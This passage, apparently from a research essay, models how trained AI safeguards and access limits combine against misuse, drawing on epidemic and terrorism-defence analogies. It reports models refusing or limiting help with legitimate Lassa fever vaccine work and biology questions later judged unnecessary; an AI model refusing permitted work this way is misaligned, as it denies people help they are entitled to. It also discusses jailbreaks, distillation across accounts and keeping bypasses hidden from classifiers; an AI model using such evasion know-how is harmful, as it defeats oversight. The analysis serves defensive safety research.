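- The Targetedness Ratio is the share of the harm that a restriction prevents divided by the share of the benefit that it destroys. (Their prose has this one upside down, but their equation has it this way round.)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a restriction is worth its cost if the product is above 1.

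Suppose that misuse of a model would do a tenth as much harm as legitimate use does good. Withdrawing the model would prevent all of the harm and lose all of the benefit, so its Targetedness Ratio, the share of harm prevented divided by the share of benefit lost, would be 1. Multiplying this by the harm-to-benefit ratio of 0.1 gives a product of 0.1, which means the benefit lost would be ten times the harm prevented. An identity check that prevented 60% of the harm and lost 2% of the benefit would have a Targetedness Ratio of 30 and a product of 3, so it would be well worth having.

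The same calculation shows why blunt measures are easier to justify in an epidemic. A general 30% cut in contacts removes harmless meetings as readily as infectious ones, but because infections multiply, the cut in the earlier example reduced new cases ten rounds later by 97%. If the cut also removes 30% of the benefit of meeting people, the Targetedness Ratio is more than 3. Turning away 30% of all AI users at random would prevent only about 30% of the misuse, for a ratio of about 1, so an access limit has to single out likely misusers to justify the benefit it removes.

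Anderljung and Hazell think that restricting a capability is most likely to be justified when the potential harm is large, later defences are weak and the restriction can be well targeted. The first two conditions fit pathogen engineering much better than programming. A company can use the same models to help find a software flaw and can repair it before anyone exploits it. Nobody can patch human bodies in the same way, and a new vaccine takes time to develop and distribute.

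Access limits in biology can also turn away many legitimate users. In 2026, a scientist described asking three AI systems for help developing a Lassa fever vaccine, which Nigeria's government had asked researchers to work on after a resurgence of the disease. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek gave substantially more help, and the scientist used it to design vaccine components for laboratory testing. The restrictions changed which company's model the scientist used but did not stop the work.

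The scientist was hindered by models that restricted certain subjects without knowing who was asking, not by an access limit. Vetted access could have solved this, but it would have to be open to small laboratories in poorer countries, which may find it harder than a famous university to prove that they are legitimate.

One scientist's account cannot show how often this happens, but a later change to Fable 5 gives some idea. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had evidently come to see most of the earlier interventions as unnecessary. Some had been triggered by everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

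Bloomfield and colleagues would have the rules allow for such cases. They sort biological data into five levels and place no restrictions on the lowest, which covers the vast majority of the data. They would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, since sharing data quickly can then do a great deal of good. Health authorities do the opposite with contact limits, tightening them during an outbreak and relaxing them afterwards.

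### Excluded users who get the ability anyway

Someone who cannot use a model, or cannot use it freely, may still be able to copy what it does. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Shah and colleagues list this as a way for a bad actor to recreate a guarded model through its ordinary interface, without stealing the weights. They also cite research in which an attacker recovered a model's approximate weights, or details of its design, by sending the model many queries.

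Access limits can slow distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers, because a useful copy needs many answers and a cap limits how many each account can collect. But someone can spread the collection across accounts that may each look like an ordinary customer's. Shah and colleagues think a model's refusals might keep the most dangerous abilities out of the copy, because the copy can't learn from explanations the model declines to give. A model without trained safeguards would lack that protection.

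Excluded users can also turn to open-weight models, which no access limit covers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of these models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

Such models now have enough of the abilities that led to the June withdrawal to matter. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) discussed a cybersecurity firm's claim that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had equalled Mythos. Fortune considered this overstated, because GLM-5.2 seemed able to find many of the same vulnerabilities but did not seem to match Mythos in everything. Even so, only about three months had passed since Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos.

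Open-weight models are also widespread and cheap to run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run compressed versions on ordinary computers, where no company can monitor them. The two million figure is a count of files, not users, and most of these models are neither powerful nor dangerous. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

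The protection from a lag of a few months depends on what the misuser needs. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) consider a criminal who uses AI agents to attack thousands of small targets and makes a profit even if most attempts fail. Such a criminal does not need the best model, so withholding it achieves little. Someone who needs an ability that only the leading models have must wait, find a way in or give up.

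The delay from access limits can be valuable if defenders use it. Project Glasswing gave companies a chance to repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. This is the best case for access limits without trained safeguards, and it resembles using contact limits temporarily until a vaccine is available. The delay ends when an open-weight model catches up, whether or not the repairs are finished.

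Zhuo and colleagues think that access controls fail once models become widely available, because even guarded models can leak or be imitated. Yet they want developers to build AI agents skilled at hacking, so that defenders can learn from them, and to confine these agents to audited test environments, which is itself a kind of access limit. Their criticism therefore applies most strongly to limits on abilities that many models already have.

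### Can restricting access make things worse?

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may undermine safety. Gomes expects that people who lose access and have no supervised alternative will variously use tools without permission, depend on foreign cloud companies or move to providers outside Western regulation. Almost nobody could then audit activity that was auditable before.

Limits on access to AI chips and tools do not always work. Despite American limits on chip exports, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced R1, an open-weight model that it claimed was comparable to leading proprietary ones. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said that their organisation suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using AI tools it had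 prohibited.

Gomes responds to the objection that poor countries' lack of computing power may be temporary because prices are falling quickly. Gomes argues that cheap access to someone else's model does not enable a country to train its own, and that cheap models are also easier to misuse.

A stronger objection is that a restriction can be worth having even if some people evade it. Anderljung and Hazell make this point about AI systems that predict toxic molecules. Some people could get around the limits by training their own system, but it is still better if fewer people can cause harm. Gomes's evidence about smuggled chips and prohibited tools does not refute this, because it shows that some people evade restrictions but not how many others gave up. Most of the employees in the survey were also not trying to hurt anyone. A restriction would reduce safety overall only if the loss of oversight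 and the harm to defenders outweighed the misuse it prevented, and Gomes offers no estimate of either.

The argument gives developers a good reason to offer an alternative when they restrict a model. Gomes expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more people on systems that can be audited, and a scientist working on Lassa fever might well prefer such a service to an unsupervised model. Gomes concedes that people who specifically want to evade oversight would still go elsewhere, and they include many of the people access limits are meant to stop.

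## How the two layers combine

Premise 4 is that trained safeguards and access limits together achieve what neither achieves alone. Testing this requires a common unit, because nobody can add a refusal rate to an account ban. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses the extra time a person needs to get harmful help because of the safeguards, assuming that people otherwise stick to the same plan.

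### Safeguards measured in days

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that its AI assistant does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a chosen level. The people it worries about are novices, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts estimate how many of them attempt the harm each year (n) and how much damage one success would do (D). The expected harm in a year is then

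n × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who tries for t days. The integral averages that chance over everyone who tries.

The developer needs three versions of p(t): p_none if there is no assistant, p_pre if the assistant has no safeguards, and p_post if it has them. The "uplift" is the expected harm with the guarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. (The printed equation for the case with no assistant contains p_pre, but the definitions call for p_none.)

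Experts estimate p_none and p_pre, and p_post follows from the rule

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of harmful requests a person makes per day when nothing blocks them, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time, in days, it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. If someone has a 20% chance of success after 50 answers from an unguarded model, they have the same chance after 50 answers from a guarded one, but getting those answers takes E(50) days longer.

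To estimate E(r), the developer employs a red team, people who deliberately attack its safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each red team member gets answered and how long that takes. A partly useful answer counts as a fraction. Red team members can start with the requests that look easiest, but a real misuser needs particular answers in a particular order, so the estimate is probably too low.

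### Why bans have their own test

In its main test, the hypothetical developer lets red team members keep working after suspicious requests that would get a customer banned. It tells them when they would have lost their account and adds time to their score. Banning them would leave them less time to look for weaknesses in the other safeguards and make the results depend more on luck.

To work out how much time to add, a separate red team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the figure for methods that testers can't legally use. The developer needs to do this only once for each set of identity checks. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the aim as a combined picture of how much safeguards slow bad actors.

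The delay from bans is the number of bans multiplied by the time each one adds. The separate test measures only the time added per ban. The number of bans comes from the main test and depends on how often the other safeguards detect something suspicious.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An attempt succeeds once the model has answered 100 harmful requests, and a person can make 10 requests a day. With no safeguards, the attempt takes 10 days. Trained safeguards add 50 days, or half a day per request. Bans add 30 days, because the person loses 10 accounts and takes 3 days to replace each one.

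People also differ in patience. Suppose the time they will invest is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, so the share still trying after t days is e^(−t/30). (The safety case counts only efforts of more than two weeks as attempts, a minimum this example ignores.)

| Protection | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 72% | 717 |
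| Trained safeguards only | 60 | 14% | 135 |
| Bans only | 40 | 26% | 264 |
| Both | 90 | 5% | 50 |

Although the delays add up, their effects on risk multiply, as in the formula for R. Trained safeguards reduce the number of successes to e^(−50/30), or 19%, of what it would otherwise be. Bans reduce it to e^(−30/30), or 37%. Together, they reduce the initial 72% to 0.72 × 0.19 × 0.37, or 5%.

As with H, however, there is no threshold below which misuse dies out. Each further 21 days of delay only halves the number of successes, from 50 to 25 and then to about 12.

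The safety case requires a developer to set its own limit. If the developer tolerates at most 100 successes per 1,000 attempts, neither layer is enough alone but the two together are, so premise 4 holds. If it tolerates 200, trained safeguards are enough without bans. If it tolerates only 20, even both layers together fall short.

A less arbitrary standard is how long the harm would take without the assistant. Suppose a person could cause it in 75 days with textbooks and a search engine. An assistant with only trained safeguards shortens this to 60 days, and one with only bans shortens it to 40. Using an assistant with both takes 90 days, so the person would be faster without it. This may be the best argument for premise 4, because only the combination removes the uplift. Some people would still succeed in other ways.

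All of these results depend on how patient people are, which nobody knows well. If people gave up after an average of 90 days instead of 30, the two layers together would leave 37% of them still trying, not 5%. The results also depend on how much patience varies from person to person. If everyone gave up after exactly 80 days, the two layers together would stop everybody, though neither would stop anyone alone.

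A mixed population has the opposite effect. Suppose half the people are casual misusers with a mean patience of 10 days and half are determined, with a mean of 50. Multiplying the separate effects gives 6.0% getting past both layers, but the true figure is 8.3%. Either layer alone discourages nearly all of the casual misusers, so adding the other mostly affects the determined ones, who are harder to discourage.

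The safety case describes the uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Shah and colleagues think that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that researchers still have to work out how that difficulty relates to overall risk. Although the arithmetic shows how two layers could satisfy premise 4, it does not show that any real pair does.

### Bans that depend on refusals

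The example so far treats the delay from bans as separate from the trained safeguards, but a developer needs a reason to ban an account. The hypothetical developer first suspends a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests, then warns them, and bans them if they continue. Shah and colleagues also suggest restricting users who often set off safety monitors.

Suppose the developer bans people only after the model has refused their requests. A model with no trained safeguards refuses nothing, so bans alone remove nobody and the share of people who persist stays at 72%. Trained safeguards alone still reduce it to 14%. The two together reduce it to 5%, because the model's refusals now lead to bans. Multiplying the separate effects would predict 14%, because bans alone have no effect.

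Breaking down the invented numbers further shows how this happens. If the model refuses 90% of tries, a person fails nine times for each answer, or 900 times in all. At 18 failures a day, that takes the 50 days in the example, so each failure takes about 27 minutes of an eight-hour day. If the developer bans an account after every 90 refusals, the person loses ten accounts. Replacing them takes 30 days, which adds 16 minutes per failure.

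Training determines how often people fail, and bans increase the time lost to each failure. If better training raised the refusal rate to 95%, the person would fail 1,900 times and lose 63 days to bans instead of 30, under the same banning rule. The time lost also depends on identity checks. If a new account took only ten minutes to open, replacing ten banned accounts would take less than two hours.

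Because refusals trigger the bans, someone who finds a prompt that gets any request past the refusals also avoids being banned, so one prompt defeats both layers.

The pairing in the safety case also differs slightly from the one in premise 4. In the safety case, the incidents that lead to bans are logged by classifiers that check requests and answers, and these classifiers are filters, not trained safeguards. A developer could count the model's own refusals instead, but if the developer relies on classifiers, a strong joint effect is evidence for combining filters with access limits.

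### Daily retraining and usage caps

Retraining and usage caps come closer to the pairing in premise 4. The hypothetical developer adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data and updates both the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours. According to the safety case, a misuser who finds a jailbreak may therefore get only a few useful answers before it stops working.

A usage cap could reduce the number of those answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a jailbreak takes two days to find and then works for every request until the developer retrains the model. The person still needs 100 answers and can use ten a day without a cap, or five a day with one.

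| Usage cap | Days needed without daily retraining | Days needed with daily retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 30 |
| Five requests a day | 22 | 60 |

Without retraining, the person spends two days finding a jailbreak and then uses it for 10 days, or for 20 under the cap. With daily retraining, they need a new jailbreak for every day of use, so each batch of answers takes three days. The cap alone adds 10 days and retraining alone adds 18, but together they add 48. If mean patience is 30 days, the share of people who persist falls from 67% with neither measure to 14% with both, whereas multiplying the separate effects would predict 26%.

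The cap limits how many answers people can collect before the next update, which keeps them from using one jailbreak for weeks. Contact limits similarly slowed the virus while vaccination coverage caught up. But the combination works only if the developer learns about the jailbreak in time. In the safety case, the developer relies on classifiers, public reports and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. If a misuser keeps a jailbreak secret and the classifiers miss it, retraining adds no protection against it.

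### Harms that need only one or two requests

Delays add up when a person needs many answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* acknowledges that its approach is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests.

Suppose two answers are enough in the invented example. Trained safeguards add half a day per request, or one day in total. The person fails about 18 times, far fewer than the 90 refusals that lead to a ban, so bans add nothing. The share who persist falls only from 99% to 96%. Some harms may happen too quickly for the developer to respond, a problem the safety case leaves for future work.

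A one-day delay can still deter impatient people. Someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate, but would lose interest within an hour, may not spend a day trying to get it. The delay is less likely to stop someone who is stuck on one step of making a pathogen.

For such a person, protection has to come before the first answer. A developer can vet people before giving them access, or filter the relevant knowledge out of the training data. Both measures directly reduce the number of successful requests, as in the formula for H. Bans would contribute very little because they come after the misuse.

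### When a developer can widen access

In the Chinese simulation, contact limits could end after about a year, once vaccination had reached enough people. A developer that first releases a model to a few users needs some comparable reason to give the rest access.

Stronger trained safeguards can be part of the reason for dropping the bans. In the worked example, dropping them always multiplies successes by 2.7. With trained safeguards that add 50 days, successes rise from 50 to 135 per 1,000 attempts. With safeguards that add 150 days, they rise only from about 2 to about 5. Contact limits become unnecessary when vaccination alone holds R below 1, but access limits never become completely unnecessary. However, the harm they prevent can become small enough that the burden on legitimate users outweighs it.

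Anthropic gave this kind of reason for widening access to its Mythos models. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that no company had safeguards strong enough to keep such models from being misused and potentially causing severe harm. Anthropic promised a general release once it had developed far stronger safeguards. Fable 5 followed 18 days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public release came less than three months after the company decided that only a handful of organisations could use such a model.

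Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". But most of the new protection for sensitive subjects came from filters, so the release does not show that trained safeguards can replace access limits.

In October, Anthropic widened access in a different way by letting more vetted security teams use its models with reduced safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that the company merged Project Glasswing and an existing verification programme into three tiers of access.

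Security teams therefore get weaker safeguards than the public in exchange for more vetting. Some countries made a similar trade during COVID-19, when they let people with proof of vaccination into places that were closed to others. Trading vetting for safeguards may be a sensible way to reduce the burden on honest users. But it uses one layer in place of the other, so we can learn little from it about what both would achieve at full strength on the same users.

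### What would correspond to coverage

Trained safeguards reach every hosted copy of a model at once, so their coverage doesn't grow gradually as vaccination coverage does. Access limits can therefore gain time only for something outside the model.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI abilities without changing which abilities exist or how widely they have spread. Trained safeguards and access limits change what models can do and who can use them, so they are not adaptation.

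Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private. It can train staff to recognise the emails, so fewer attacks succeed. It can keep some false documents on its servers, so stolen files are less useful.

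They recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. It also lets the developer see how people use the model while it still has few users.

In the uplift model, adaptation reduces the damage from a success or the chance that an attempt succeeds, and leaves the evasion cost unchanged. This makes it possible to calculate how much adaptation would replace an access limit. If the limit adds y days and people's mean patience is m days, removing it leaves expected harm unchanged once adaptation has cut the damage per success by

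1 − e^(−y/m)

For the 30 days of bans in the example, the expression equals 63%. It is similar to the vaccination coverage needed to lift contact limits, and stricter access limits require more adaptation before a developer can drop them. However, meeting this threshold only keeps harm at its previous level.

Society may adapt slowly. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking took decades to put in place after its effects were widely understood. Meanwhile, restricting AI abilities becomes less practical as more developers can afford to build them. The computing needed to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

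### How many software flaws have been fixed

Cybersecurity has the best available measure of adaptation because people can count the flaws that software makers have fixed. Anthropic publishes such a count for open-source software. The May figures are from a post on the security site Openwall (2026), and the November figures are from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
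|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

By this measure, coverage doubled in just over five months. But the number of reported flaws without a known fix also grew, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At the average pace over that period, fixing those flaws would take nearly four years even if nobody reported any more. Health officials know roughly how many people a vaccination programme has to reach, but the number of known flaws may grow as better models find new ones.

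*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower count from an outside source, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found only 217 fixes from Project Glasswing after seven months. Part of the difference may come from fixes that maintainers release without a public notice, which Anthropic scans for. By both counts, most reported flaws appear to be still open.

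In May, Anthropic attributed the delay mainly to a shortage of people to check reports and to write and release fixes. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. As with vaccination, protection could therefore be reasonable on average but very low for some groups, in this case software that depends on volunteers.

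A fix protects only the people who install it. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) describes a Verizon study of flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists because attackers already use them. Organisations had completely fixed only about a quarter of those detected in their systems. If software makers fixed 80% of flaws and users installed half of the fixes, only 40% of flaws would be closed. Expected damage would fall by 40% only if attackers chose flaws at random.

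Anthropic's stated condition for the general release of its Mythos-class models was stronger safeguards, which in epidemic terms means a more effective vaccine rather than higher coverage. It did not make the release depend on any of these numbers. As of 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, or 14%.

### How long a head start defenders need

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the chance that defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable tool. The plan in question gives selected defenders early access and later releases the model's weights to everyone. If defenders deploy protection at an average rate μ, attackers obtain a substitute at an average rate λ, and early access lasts for a time τ, the chance that the defenders finish first is

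μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's illustrative baseline, a defender needs about five months on average (μ = 2.5 a year) and an attacker needs just over a year (λ = 0.95). Three months of early access then gives the defender a 42% chance of success. Doubling the early-access period to six months raises this to 60%, while doubling the defender's speed instead raises it to 65%.

If defenders are slow, even a long head start achieves little. In another of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A year of early access succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would make almost no difference. It also took roughly three months before an open-weight model could find many of the same flaws as Mythos, although that is only one case.

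The formula describes a single defender, so a developer also has to consider how many others remain unprotected. Commey concludes that early access for a selected group can substitute for broad access only if the group's coverage and speed are similar to those of everyone exposed. Project Glasswing had about 50 partners in May. They could repair their own software, but much of the software they and others relied on belonged to maintainers who were already asking for more time.

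A developer needs much better evidence that defenders are ready before publishing a model's weights than before widening access to a hosted model. If it widens hosted access too soon, it can remove users again, but it cannot recall published weights.

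## Pathogens that evolve and people who choose

Premise 5 is that the adversary's response does not undo what the two layers gain together. Pathogens can't plan, but they do respond to vaccination. A mutation can let a pathogen infect vaccinated people, which epidemiologists call escape, and such a mutation gains a bigger advantage as more people are vaccinated. Adaptation alone therefore doesn't break the comparison between epidemics and AI misuse, but the comparison would break if access limits did not slow adaptation by people in the way that contact limits slow it in pathogens.

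### How vaccination favours resistant strains

Rella, Kulikova and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic like COVID-19 among 10 million people over three years to study how vaccine-resistant strains arise. Vaccination began after the first year. R alternated between 2.52, when people mixed freely, and 0.77, when rising infections had led to contact limits or more cautious behaviour. Each day, every person infected with the original strain had a chance, one in a million in the main results, of developing a strain that the vaccine did not stop at all.

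Let S be the number of people with no immunity and V the number whose only protection is the vaccine. The original strain can infect only the S people, while the resistant strain can infect both groups. If the strains are otherwise equally infectious, as Rella and colleagues assumed, the resistant strain's R is larger by a factor of

(S + V)/S

When 60% of people have had the vaccine and nobody has immunity from a past infection, the original strain's R is 2.52 × 0.4, or about 1, so it has stopped growing. The resistant strain's R is still 2.52, which is 2.5 times as high. The paper's text prints this ratio the other way round, but its growth formulas give 2.5.

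The risk of escape in the simulation was greatest at about this point. The resistant strain had less of an advantage earlier in the campaign, and fewer mutations arose later because fewer people carried the original strain. The worst combination was high vaccination coverage, many infections and free mixing, which occurs if a country drops its contact limits shortly before it finishes vaccinating.

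Contact limits reduced the risk partly by making resistant mutations rarer. If each infected person has a one-in-a-million chance per day of producing a resistant infection, 20,000 infected people produce one about every 50 days, and 1,000 produce one about every 1,000 days. Limits also made new strains more likely to die out. With R at 2.52, a strain that starts with one infection dies out by luck only about 10% of the time. With R at 0.77, each case leads to fewer than one other on average, so the strain usually dies out. Rella and colleagues counted a strain as established once it had infected 1,000 people. At the main mutation rate, no resistant strain became established during a period of low transmission.

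Rella and colleagues then added one extra period of contact limits, centred on the moment when 60% of people had been vaccinated. Longer and stricter limits both reduced the risk, and length mattered more. But given the number of infections worldwide, they thought a partly or fully resistant strain was bound to become established eventually. Limits could allow more time to develop new vaccines.

### When more vaccination leaves more birds infected

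Iwami, Suzuki and Takeuchi (2009), in *Paradox of Vaccination*, modelled bird flu in poultry using figures from a 2003 outbreak in the Netherlands. They found that vaccinating more birds can lead to more infections when a resistant strain emerges. In the model, the vaccine stopped the original strain completely but lost 35% of its protection against the resistant strain, which was also milder. Raising coverage from 13.5% to 30.3% could increase the number of infected birds.

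This number is how many birds are infected at one time once the epidemic has settled, not how many ever catch the infection. While both strains circulate in the model, the number of new infections per day stays the same as coverage rises. Birds with the milder strain survive and remain infectious for about 18 days instead of 14, so more birds are infected at once. When the resistant strain is deadlier than the original, more vaccination always reduces the number infected at one time.

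Contact limits made vaccine resistance much less of a problem. In the Dutch outbreak, measures such as culling infected flocks and restricting movement cut the original strain's R0 from 6.53 to 1.22. In the model, a resistant strain had to weaken the vaccine's protection by more than 5.6% to take hold without these measures, and by more than 37.2% with them. Vaccination could still eradicate the disease if protection fell by up to 20.1% without the measures, and by up to 88.6% with them.

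Something similar may have happened in China, which made poultry vaccination compulsory in September 2005. Over the following year, bird flu broke out in 12 provinces, and a new variant replaced the older ones. The vaccine seemed to give little immunity against it. Iwami and colleagues suspected that vaccination had helped the new variant spread, but acknowledged that some researchers doubted this.

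People who have just been vaccinated may be especially important for escape, because they can still catch the original strain while their developing immunity already favours resistant mutants. *Substantial impact of post-vaccination contacts on cumulative infections during viral epidemics* (Rochman, Wolf and Koonin, 2021) describes a model in which a less than tenfold change in how much this group mixed could alter total infections by more than 20%. If the resistant strain spread almost as well as the original, faster vaccination did not always reduce infections. Contact limits for the newly vaccinated could therefore be worthwhile, and would be needed only until immunity had developed.

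### Where access limits slow adaptation

Refusal training creates a pressure similar to the one vaccination creates. A method for getting past refusals becomes useful only once a model refuses requests, and people then copy the methods that work.

Access limits can slow the search for flaws in a safeguard by reducing the number of attempts, just as fewer infections give a virus fewer chances to mutate. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a flaw, the probability of finding at least one is 86% with 1,000 attempts and 18% with 100. This is also a reason to release a new safeguard to a small group first, so that fewer people can probe it while it is still weak.

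However, contact limits also work by making new strains die out, and access limits have no equivalent effect on bypass methods. A resistant strain must keep infecting people or it disappears. In the simulation by Rella and colleagues, a few months of low transmission could eliminate a resistant strain that nobody had detected. But someone who finds a flaw in a safeguard can write it down and use it months later, after the developer has relaxed the limits, unless the developer has fixed the flaw by then.

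### What people can do that a virus cannot

People can also learn from attempts that fail, which a virus cannot do. *Vaccines Alone Cannot Slow the Evolution of SARS-CoV-2* (Van Egeren, Stoddard and colleagues, 2023) studies variants that need more than one mutation to evade immunity. A virus with only the first mutation has to spread for long enough to acquire the second. If its R is below 1, its line will eventually die out, usually before that happens. Contact limits can therefore block this route to escape by lowering R.

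A person can keep a promising idea even if it has achieved nothing so far, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts they need. For example, opening a combination lock with three ten-digit dials may take 1,000 tries without clues, but at most 30 if each dial clicks at the right digit. A limit of 100 tries would stop someone without clues nine times out of ten, but it would not stop someone who can hear the clicks. The effect of an access limit therefore depends on how much people learn from each attempt, as well as on how many attempts they get.

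Contact limits reduce a virus's opportunities wherever people follow them, but a usage cap on one company's model does not stop someone from practising as much as they like on other models. What they learn will not always transfer, but the company can no longer tell from its cap how much practice they have had.

Sharing successful methods weakens individual caps further. If 10,000 people may each make ten attempts, they can make 100,000 in total, and one success is enough if the person who finds it tells the others. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* points out that the people who find and share such methods may have no harmful purpose. Vetting applicants for bad intentions would not remove these people. A mutation in one patient can also affect everyone in an epidemic, but the new strain can reach others only through a chain of infections, while a published method can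 reach thousands of people at once.

### Defending against chance and against choice

Researchers who study terrorism have worked out how defences should change when the threat comes from people who can choose. Zhuang and Bier (2007) object that the "all-hazards" approach to emergencies, which looks for protections that work against both natural disasters and attacks, does not explicitly consider how terrorists will respond. Guards at one building may make terrorists choose another, whereas a sea wall does not make a storm more likely to hit another town.

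*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best ways to divide a limited budget between sites. A defender facing chance events should concentrate on the sites where spending has the greatest effect, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Without protection, site A would suffer damage of 10 and site B damage of 7. Each unit of spending reduces the damage by 2 if spent at A or by 1 if spent at B. The defender has three units to spend.

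| Spending | Damage if A is hit | Damage if B is hit | Average if chance picks the site | Damage if an attacker picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three units on A | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Two on A, one on B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Concentrating defenses on A works better against random threats because each unit of defense achieves more there. An attacker who sees this will target B, so the defender should accept slightly worse average protection to avoid leaving B an easy target.

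For an AI developer, the sites correspond to alternative routes to the same help, such as a hosted model, a stolen copy of its weights or an approved user's account. A user of the hosted model has to get past both trained safeguards and access limits, so the two protect the same route. Adding a second layer of protection to that route may therefore achieve less than protecting a route that has none.

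An opponent who chooses targets can be easier to defend against than one who strikes at random. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) compares attacks on ten American cities whose expected losses differed widely. Defensibility, roughly the share of the damage that a good defence can prevent, averaged 53% against an attacker who picked the most valuable undefended city, but less than 9% against random attacks. Defence prevented more of the damage from the deliberate attacker because that attacker targeted the few cities worth defending, while random attacks often hit undefended cities.

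This favours safeguards that focus on the worst kinds of misuse. Someone who wants to make a pathogen spread more easily needs particular knowledge, which a developer can protect more strongly than the rest of biology. This strategy would work less well against criminals who can profit from almost any insecure computer.

### Moving to an easier target

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models an attacker who can see how well each target is defended. The attacker multiplies each target's value to them by the chance of success and attacks the target with the highest result. The defender does not know exactly what the attacker values. Protecting one target reduces the chance of success there but makes an attack on another target more likely.

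Someone who could misuse either of two AI models faces the same choice. Suppose success with model A is worth 10 to them and success with the less capable model B is worth 6. Without safeguards, they would succeed 90% of the time with either, so they choose A, for an expected value of 9 rather than 5.4. If A's trained safeguards then cut their chance of success to 50%, A's expected value falls to 5 and they switch to B, a less useful tool with which they still succeed 90% of the time.

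If the harm they do is proportional to the value they get, it has fallen by 40%. The developer of A then adds access limits, which cut the chance of success there from 50% to 10%. Under the formula for H, this is a large further reduction in successful requests, but the second layer prevents no harm from this person because they had already left A.

If B were worth only 1 to this person, they would instead stay with A until their chance of success fell below 9%, so both layers would reduce the harm. Substitution therefore weakens premise 5 most when other models are nearly as good for the person's purpose. Open-weight models are already nearly as good for some kinds of cybercrime, but someone who needs an ability found only in the leading models has no substitute.

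Switching models can be easy. The scientist working on a Lassa fever vaccine did it after two models with safeguards gave only limited help. Terrorists have similarly switched targets, attacking businesses and private individuals more as governments better protected official and military buildings.

Bier concludes that a target can be too secure. If the attacker's alternative would do more damage, the defender may prefer to leave the first target somewhat vulnerable even if protecting it costs nothing. An AI company could similarly reason that it is better for a misuser to use its monitored service, where it may notice them, than a downloaded model. But the company cannot leave a flaw open only for people who would otherwise do something worse. Others would use it too, including some who would have given up.

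In the published version of *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) found that defenders do better if one of them allocates resources for all the sites. A company that protects only its own model has no reason to consider the misuse it diverts to its competitors. Vaccination usually has the opposite effect on others, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect them.

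Bier also found that as the number of targets grows, a defender can keep reducing the risk at reasonable cost only if the number of valuable targets is limited. Models good enough for a given kind of misuse are valuable targets, and the number of such models tends to grow as other developers catch up with the leaders.

Both versions of the work conclude that the defender should make the defences public, because defences deter only attackers who know about them. The model covers how strongly each target is defended, not instructions that might help someone get in, so it does not imply that an AI company should publish every detail of its safeguards. It also leaves out hackers who attack the most secure system for the challenge, and some people test AI safeguards for the same reason.

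### One flaw that defeats both layers

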